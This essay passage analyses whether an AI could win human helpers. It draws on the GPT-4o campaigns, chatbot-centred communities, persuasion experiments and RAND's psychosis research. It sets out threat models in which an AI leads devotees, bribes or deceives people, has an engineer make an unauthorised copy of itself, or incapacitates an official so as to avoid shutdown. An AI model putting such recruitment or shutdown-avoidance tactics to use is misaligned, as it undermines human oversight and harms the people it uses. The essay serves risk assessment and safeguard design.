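Many people who campaigned against GPT-4o's removal had practical complaints, and attachment to a product is neither delusion nor worship. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts about the first removal and found signs of personal attachment in 402 (27 percent). Only 6.3 percent expressed both attachment and a practical dependence on the model. Some users had spent a long time building their work around GPT-4o and lost access without notice. Others objected mainly to having no choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, includes a user who cried all morning and others who found GPT-5 worse at some tasks.

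None of these complaints requires a false belief. A user can know that GPT-4o is a program, miss the way it responded and be right that the replacement is different. Some campaigners called the model a friend or colleague, but such language is poor evidence of illness, since people also speak that way about cars and ships.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts show that activity persisted over eight months, but not how many people campaigned, since one person can write hundreds of posts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez assumed in 2025, that would be 190,000 people. The percentage is low partly because OpenAI restored the model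 only for subscribers, and most people who chose it probably never campaigned.

The protests seem to have changed what OpenAI did. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. The campaign thus helped keep the model available for about six more months. Its demand was easy to meet, since OpenAI could satisfy paying customers by restoring a menu option. The campaigners could not stop OpenAI from retiring the model in February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

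The two campaigns are a small test of the memetic cocoon argument, which holds that a human following makes an AI harder to shut down. Lopez suggested that future models would learn from the first campaign that such protests work. They could also learn from the second campaign that a company may wait, reduce the number of users and then retire the model anyway.

Some people with strong attachments to AI systems have also formed lasting communities. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, where community building and mutual support made up 11.62 percent of discussions. Moderators protect the forum from outsiders, and members defend one another against critics. One member wrote that they could not tell colleagues, family or friends about the relationship. Hiding an embarrassing relationship takes some discretion, though it is much easier than hiding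 a crime that the police are investigating. The secrecy also suggests that the member still had an everyday life outside the relationship.

### What these groups lack compared with cults

Lopez rejects the word "cult". According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, she told Rolling Stone that the AI systems are not acting together and that people are organising themselves around their conversations. The cult researcher Matthew Remski, quoted in CultNEWS101 (2025), calls spiralism "a shared spiritual hobby with a very powerful and ambivalent agitator". The difference between spiralism and a cult is clearest when spiralism is compared with Heaven's Gate and Aum Shinrikyo.

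| | Heaven's Gate and Aum Shinrikyo | Spiral communities and the GPT-4o campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | One or two people whose decisions everyone followed | Many separate chatbots with no common plan |
| Money and premises | Businesses, shared housing and, in Aum's case, land and laboratories | Mostly forums and services that companies own |
| Mutual supervision | Daily reports, partners who checked on members and, in Aum, violence | Moderators who can remove a post |
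| Costly commitments | Families, careers and sometimes lives | Time, reputation and perhaps a subscription |

The lack of a leader matters most, because no one can change the beliefs of the whole group as Applewhite did. In the spiral communities, each user has a separate AI persona, whose views often follow the user's. Lopez found some personas that opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did. Nobody can give all these people the same order, so even thousands of them may be less useful to an AI than one disciplined group of 40.

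It is also hard to tell devotion from enthusiasm when nobody supervises members or requires sacrifices of them. A person who posts every day may be ready to give up a career for the AI, or may lose interest next month. Lopez noticed that activity fell in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and that some users went back to their earlier interests. Members of Heaven's Gate had to choose between the group and their families, so those who stayed had shown how much they would give up, but almost nobody has asked spiralists to make such a choice.

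### What a persistent AI agent could supply

A persistent AI agent, which keeps its memory and continues working between conversations, could supply some of the missing leadership. It could present the same character and doctrine to every follower, remember what each had promised and answer at any hour. Technically, this would be the easiest part of a leader's role for it to fill. But spiralists are attached to companions they each helped to shape, and they might not accept one leader instead.

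The company that runs the system can also interfere with it. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Campaigners noticed and protested. If a company could replace an AI leader between two messages, the leader would have a weak hold on its followers unless it ran on computers that the company did not control.

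Money would be less of an obstacle, because an agent could earn some online or ask for donations. It would probably need a person to rent a house or sign a contract, and that person could keep the money or the keys. An agent could also collect daily reports and compare them for contradictions, but it would need people on the spot to stop members from leaving, as Aum's leaders did.

It is most doubtful that followers would make major personal sacrifices for an agent. An agent could ask them to leave their jobs or families, but neither the spiral communities nor the GPT-4o campaign shows that many would agree. As far as anyone knows, no such agent directed either group, so the two cases also don't show that the request would fail.

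### Whether persuasive AI can produce devotion

To build a following beyond people who already love chatbots, an AI would have to win over strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it could. The paper reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

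In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most could win bonuses of up to £1,000. A control group had an unrelated conversation with an AI.

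| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of people. The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

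The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, about three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. That was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

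A helper who followed that pattern would be willing on the day but indifferent by the following summer. The sacrifice was also tiny, since participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received and risked nothing. Tripling such gifts doesn't mean an AI would triple the share of people who join a movement, let alone the share who would hide its activities from colleagues for a year.

The method of persuasion differs too. The AI changed opinions about policy mainly by supplying many factual claims, accurate or not, whereas Galanter found that people joined the Unification Church when they formed stronger ties inside the group than outside it. A single conversation with a stranger can't create such ties, but months of talking with a chatbot sometimes do, as the grief over GPT-4o shows.

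The experiments therefore tested persuasion without a relationship, while the GPT-4o campaign involved people who had relationships with a system that had no evident plan to persuade anyone. An AI that both formed relationships and tried to persuade might have more lasting effects than one that did only one of these, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research. To test devotion properly, researchers would also have to ask people to give up something they would miss, and check a year later whether they were still willing to do so. They could ask for modest sacrifices, but no ethics committee would let them ask people to give up their lives, as Applewhite's followers did.

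## How confusing the two distorts estimates of an AI's human support

Nobody has tested how many people would make lasting sacrifices for an AI, so any estimate of its human support depends partly on guesses. Anyone who treats psychosis and devotion as one condition can overestimate that support by counting every chatbot user with signs of psychosis as a potential agent. They can also underestimate it by concluding, from how impaired these users are, that an AI could have no capable followers.

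Some accounts of the security risk come close to the first error. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, a forecast for business readers, predicts that hostile states will try to induce psychosis in order to steal sensitive information or sabotage infrastructure. But stealing information takes planning and discretion, which psychosis tends to reduce. The physician Matthew Turner, writing for the security website HSToday, uses the term "AI-induced psychosis" for a future tactic that could "entirely realign the beliefs" of chosen people. Someone whose beliefs had changed but who still thought clearly would be a convert, and a psychiatrist might find no disorder to treat.

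Counts of psychotic users are also a poor measure of an AI's power to create followers. In October 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a study of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) puts the number at 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, 17 of whom were in their first psychotic episode. In most cases the chatbot had reinforced ideas that were already distorted, and it had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The 28 were also younger than the other patients, so few of them probably held positions of trust. The study used psychiatric records, so it could not count converts who had no reason to seek care.

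The second error is to take the rates of hospital admission and job loss among people harmed by chatbots and apply them to everyone an AI might win over. This is a numerical version of the argument that depends on two meanings of "deluded".

### A worked estimate with invented numbers

A rough estimate of useful helpers multiplies the number of believers by the share who pass each of four tests:

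*H* = *N* × *w* × *a* × *s* × *d*

*N* is the number of believers and *H* is the expected number of useful helpers. The other variables are the shares who would act (*w*), can do the task (*a*), stay steady (*s*) and keep it quiet (*d*). These shares follow the five components of usefulness. Access is included in *a* because an engineer without a post at the data centre can't do the task.

The table applies this to a large impaired group and a small devoted one, using only invented inputs. The two tasks are the parcel errand and the year of secret work at a data centre.

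| Input | Impaired, errand | Devoted, errand | Impaired, year | Devoted, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Would act | 5% | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| Can do the task | 60% | 95% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Stay steady | 70% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Keep it quiet | 80% | 95% | 10% | 50% |
| **Expected helpers** | **1,680** | **514** | **0.05** | **1** |

The impaired group supplies about three times as many helpers for the errand, while the devoted group supplies 20 times as many for the year of skilled work. Someone making the first error would read only the top row and conclude that the impaired group was 100 times as valuable. Someone making the second would look only at the 0.05 figure and conclude that the AI had no chance of finding a capable helper.

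If the calculation uses the impaired group's inputs, even the roughly 560,000 weekly users in OpenAI's estimate would yield only 0.28 expected helpers for the year of work.

An expected value of 1 doesn't guarantee a helper. If each of the 1,000 devoted people independently has a one in 1,000 chance of passing every test, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the impaired group.

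The table also shows how many people would begin the year of work and fail. In the devoted group, four capable people would start, and three of them would quit or reveal the work. In the impaired group, ten would start, with about 199 expected failures for every success. Since one failure may expose the whole arrangement, an AI might reasonably decide not to use either group.

### Which inputs reverse the ranking

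Which group ranks higher as a source of people for the errand depends mainly on willingness. If about 1.5 percent of the impaired group would act, instead of 5 percent, the two groups would supply equal numbers. The ranking hardly matters for a single parcel, because the AI needs one person and both groups contain hundreds, but it would matter if the AI needed thousands of separate errands done.

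For the year of work, the impaired group would match the devoted group if it had 2 million members instead of 100,000. With 100,000 members, it would also supply one expected helper if 25 percent of them stayed steady and 40 percent kept quiet. Those shares would be surprising in acute mania but less so in delusional disorder, so an estimate needs to distinguish between psychotic illnesses as well as between psychosis and devotion.

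The estimate no longer favors the devoted group if only 1 percent of its members would act, instead of 20 percent. This percentage also has the least evidence behind it of any input. People have donated part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI and have campaigned for GPT-4o, but neither is comparable to committing crimes for a year. If devotion to an AI remains a hobby, both groups will probably be nearly useless for such work.

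### Why multiplying the shares can mislead

The multiplication is correct only if each share describes the people who passed the earlier tests. An estimator usually has separate averages for the whole group, and multiplying those gives too low a figure if the qualities tend to occur together. In the impaired group, ten people would start the year of work, 5 percent would stay steady and 10 percent would keep quiet. The expected number who do both would be 0.05 if the two qualities were unrelated, but ten times as many, 0.5, if everyone who stayed steady also kept quiet.

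Anyone with a clinical delusion who still holds a skilled job has probably kept some steadiness and discretion too. A few such people could account for most of the impaired group's usefulness to an AI, and the group's average would not show this.

Other qualities tend not to occur together. A person in mania may be most willing just when their judgement is failing, and the most devoted member of a strict group may leave the job that gave them access. Multiplying the averages then overestimates how many people have both qualities. For example, if half of a group is willing and half has access, multiplying gives a quarter with both, but nobody has both if all the willing members have resigned from the jobs that gave them access.

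The calculation also ignores how members of a movement affect one another. Suppose each of three members has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year. If the task needs all three, the chance of success is about 51 percent (0.8³). If any one of them can finish it alone, the chance is about 99 percent (1 − 0.2³). The difference comes from how the group organises the work, and isolated users can't organise work together.

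*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises research on how strongly groups influence their members. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after others had deliberately given a wrong answer. A 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such studies found a large average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. In a 2023 replication, people conformed about a third of the time, close to Asch's original result. The experiments make it plausible that confidence and doubts spread among a group's members, although agreeing with strangers about a line is far easier than keeping a secret for a year.

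Mutual influence can therefore hurt an AI as well as help it. If a scandal would make all three members quit, having spares doesn't protect the AI against it. Adding members also adds people who could reveal the work. If each of ten members has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that none does is about 60 percent.

### What RAND's *Manipulating Minds* covers

*Manipulating Minds*, by Elina Treyger, Joseph Matveyenko and Lynsay Ayer of RAND, examines the security risk in detail. RAND announced the study in its December 2025 newsletter, *Passive Defenses in Major War*, and asked whether America's adversaries could use AI to provoke psychosis widely or within particular groups.

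Secondary accounts disagree about how many cases the RAND researchers found. *What Is Chatbot-Induced Psychosis?*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, gives 43 public cases, mostly from press reports and AI incident databases, while Kiplinger gives 49. RAND's summary gives no total and describes the evidence as sparse and uneven. Either number would support the same conclusions, because a collection of publicised cases can't show how common the problem is.

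According to Mehr News, more than half of the people in these cases had earlier mental health problems, though some had no recorded risk factor. Most of the cases were not fatal. Typical outcomes were stopping medication, isolation, changes in personality and admission to a psychiatric hospital, none of which would help an AI get work done.

RAND considers three scenarios. In the first, which it calls "epistemic drift", ordinary chatbots accidentally reinforce delusions. In the second, an adversary deliberately uses AI to cause them. The third involves an artificial general intelligence whose aims conflict badly with those of its developers. RAND finds that technical, psychological, commercial and strategic constraints limit the damage in all three.

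Kiplinger's summary describes three of the limits more concretely: leading AI companies would probably notice a foreign campaign quickly, many people are unlikely to be susceptible, and beliefs are hard to turn into actions. The last limit applies less to devotion. Heaven's Gate turned belief into daily routines that members followed for years, so RAND's reassurance about psychosis doesn't apply to organised believers.

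According to Kiplinger, the likely targets are senior officials and people close to them, because driving whole populations into delusion would be much harder. In one hypothetical example, a target comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and that people must listen to it. Whether this is psychosis depends on how the person otherwise functions. An official who believed this but slept, worked and reasoned normally would be closer to an ideological devotee, and would be much more useful to a capable AI than one who was visibly ill.

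RAND expects accidental cases to stay limited and is more concerned about a hostile state or a misaligned AGI targeting particular people. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* adds that the risk could grow as AI systems become more advanced, if someone deliberately exploits how they reinforce beliefs, or if they are poorly aligned. There is no estimate of how likely these possibilities are.

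Mehr News reports that the researchers' model combines regular chatbot use, the vulnerable share of the population, the length and intensity of conversations, and the chance of entering a reinforcement loop. The researchers present the results as a way to explore policy, not as a forecast. The model estimates how many people might become ill. An estimate of how many would help an AI would also have to account for willingness, ability, steadiness and discretion, and include people who never became ill.

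Mehr News' account excludes many of those people. It distinguishes psychosis from common false beliefs largely by the distress and loss of functioning that follow, so a calm convert who keeps a job doesn't count as a case. This is sensible in a study of psychosis, but a low count of cases isn't evidence that an AI would have few capable followers. RAND acknowledges that estimates of the risk depend largely on how people define the condition.

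### Harm from disabling people and help from recruiting them

According to Turner's summary, RAND thinks AI-induced psychosis could damage national security by affecting either very many people or a few in sensitive positions. An extreme version of the first would resemble the Rwandan genocide, with one group deluded into destroying another, but RAND considers this unlikely. A small rise in suicides, homicides and other violent crime is more plausible and could become serious over several years in a large population.

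None of this requires an AI to gain a single helper. Disabling people and recruiting them depend on opposite things.

| | Disabling people | Recruiting people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's judgement | Has to fail | Has to keep working |
| More severe illness | Usually increases the harm | Usually reduces the help |
| Control afterwards | The damage may need none | The person has to keep following requests |
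| Number affected | Harm can add up across a population | One well-placed person may be enough |

An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown might benefit if the official responsible for ordering the shutdown became too ill to work. But the benefit would be unreliable, since a deputy could take over and a sudden illness might prompt an investigation of the official's conversations. The official would be a victim, not a helper, so estimates of the AI's following should not include them.

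Violence linked to a chatbot needs the same care. One of Turner's examples is the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and he writes that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it. If so, the attacker used an AI for his own purpose. The case is relevant to whether chatbots assist violence, but it is not evidence that an AI can obtain human support.

### Could an AI make up for a helper's impairment?

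One objection to the worked estimate is that it judges impaired people as if they were working alone. A capable AI could do the planning, break a task into small steps, remind the person of each one and change the plan when something went wrong. This would help people with disorganised thinking, who find long tasks hard because they forget steps or lose track of their order.

Jaswant Singh Chail's attempt to kill the Queen gives the objection some support. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts that he walked to Windsor Castle from a nearby motel with a loaded crossbow, and that an assessment after his arrest found him psychotic. His companion chatbot had called his plan "very wise". Turner adds that he spent two hours in the grounds before police stopped him. A psychotic person completed several steps of a dangerous plan. The chatbot approved of the plan but apparently did not help him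 make it, and a more capable system might have organised more of it.

But Chail came up with the plan himself. An AI with a different aim would have needed him to accept its instructions and keep understanding them as the AI intended. An AI's planning also can't give a person sleep, a trusted job or the self-control to act normally in front of colleagues. The data-centre engineer must answer unexpected questions, and consulting a chatbot before each answer would look odd.

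In the invented example, suppose the AI's planning doubled the share of the impaired group who could do the year of work, from 0.5 to 1 percent, and raised the share who stayed steady from 5 to 20 percent. The group would then supply 0.4 helpers instead of 0.05. But the AI could offer the same planning to devoted people. If it also doubled the share of them who could do the work and raised the share who stayed steady from 50 to 80 percent, they would supply 3.2. The objection is more persuasive for short tasks, where the AI could watch each step and the helper would need to cope for only an hour or two.

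### Would devoted people keep serving the AI?

Devoted people may serve their own understanding of a doctrine instead of the AI's aim. A follower who believed an AI was a god of peace might refuse to harm anyone for it, and another might decide a newer model was the true god. Human movements lose members even when a leader is present, as the Unification Church and Aum did.

Current chatbots may be especially bad at keeping followers to one doctrine. *Folie a machine*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts them with cult leaders and scammers, who have agendas. A chatbot seems to have none and reinforces whatever delusion a user is most prone to, so the number of believers would greatly overstate the support available for any one aim. If an AI did promote a single doctrine, its followers would argue over what the doctrine meant, as the followers of human leaders do.

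The worked estimate counts desertion as part of steadiness, but it assumes that everyone who stays is serving the AI's aim. If half of them were serving a rival interpretation, the devoted group would supply 0.5 helpers for the year of work instead of 1, which is still more than the impaired group would supply. A split could do more damage than this loss of helpers, because former members know names and plans and may want to stop the people they left.

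This objection therefore makes devotion less valuable to an AI, but devoted people could still be useful. Some members of Aum's inner circle later confessed, but only after the group had carried out murders and two sarin attacks. An AI might need loyalty only until a task was finished. If it depended on a movement for many years, disputes over doctrine would become a much larger problem.

### Paid and unwitting helpers

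The third objection is that an AI needs no believers, because it could pay people or deceive them about the purpose of their work. This objection is the most damaging to the argument that an AI without devoted followers would be helpless.

Ordinary couriers suit the parcel errand better than either group in the table. They expect to carry packages for strangers, and they are healthy and steady enough to hold a job. Suppose a million people do odd jobs, half would accept the errand for a normal fee, and 90 percent of those would complete it without attracting attention. The AI would have 450,000 potential helpers, compared with 1,680 in the impaired group.

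An unwitting helper can't reveal a purpose they don't know, but they can easily describe the work to a friend or the police. They may also stop when they learn the truth, as most ordinary members of Aum did. Deception works best for tasks that look normal on their own, such as renting a building or translating a document. It works much less well for the engineer, who has to know the copy is unauthorised to hide it.

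A paid accomplice could also agree knowingly, but the AI would have to find that person first. If it offered bribes to 20 engineers, all 20 refused, and each had a 5 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 percent. A devoted believer with the right job would be safer to ask. Devotion is therefore most valuable for secret work that needs informed consent. For most other tasks, paying people is simpler and avoids disputes over doctrine.

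People can also act from ordinary grievances, without psychosis or a new faith. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, whose players included former federal officials. The players dealt with an imagined Chinese campaign that exploited anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They judged that the campaign's messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. These judgements come from games about hostility towards AI, so they don't measure how much support an AI could gain.

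### What safeguards would catch and miss

Many proposed safeguards aim to detect psychosis or stop chatbots from making it worse. *On 'AI psychosis'* describes proposals by Keshavan and colleagues in *World Psychiatry*, including filters that detect long, circular conversations and a rule that chatbots refuse to play along with delusions. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots in simulated psychosis scenarios. According to the summary, Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely.

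Protecting people who are ill is reason enough to use these measures. They could also reduce the number of impaired people available for simple errands. But a chatbot that handles delusions perfectly might still persuade a healthy person that it deserved loyalty, and a psychosis test would not detect that. A filter for circular conversations would also miss a convert who asked short, practical questions and kept regular hours.

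Some users fall between the two groups. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes people who become preoccupied with ideas they developed with a chatbot but remain below the threshold of illness. It suggests that the spiral communities may be one form of this preoccupation. A filter might detect the most absorbed of these users, but would be less likely to detect someone who had adopted the doctrine and returned to work.

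RAND recommends screening patients for heavy chatbot use, but this would reach only people who see a doctor. Its proposal to train people in high-value positions who have no known history of psychosis comes closer to protecting potential converts. RAND also wants developers to publish how often their models reinforce delusional beliefs. A similar measure for recruitment would record the system's requests to people, such as requests for money, secrecy, workplace access or unexplained errands. It could reveal attempts to recruit people regardless of their state of mind.

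Ordinary security controls have the same advantage. If two engineers must approve any new copy of an AI system, one engineer can't make a copy alone, whether devoted, bribed or deceived. These controls can fail when several people cooperate, so they would work less well against a movement with members in the same workplace.

Treating conviction as illness would make these safeguards worse. People with psychosis already face stigma at work, and most never commit violence. If doctors or companies treated them as possible agents of an AI, some would hide their symptoms and miss early care. The suspicion would also almost always be wrong. If ten (an invented number) of the 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania were working for an AI, 55,999 uninvolved people would be suspected for every real helper.

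Mistaking devotion for delusion would also harm believers. A person who thinks chatbots are conscious, or who belongs to a small religion built around one, may be mistaken without needing treatment. An authority that calls such people psychotic can dismiss their views and perhaps detain them, even though the label is not evidence that they intend harm. They may then trust each other more and outsiders less, which is the kind of separation that strict groups try to create.

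*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the choice of terms affects research, clinical care, software and policy. It criticises both "AI psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis", the second because it implies that the AI caused the illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) considers whether the condition should be a distinct clinical entity. An agreed diagnosis might help doctors count and treat patients more consistently. It would not help anyone count devoted followers, most of whom would not be found in clinics.
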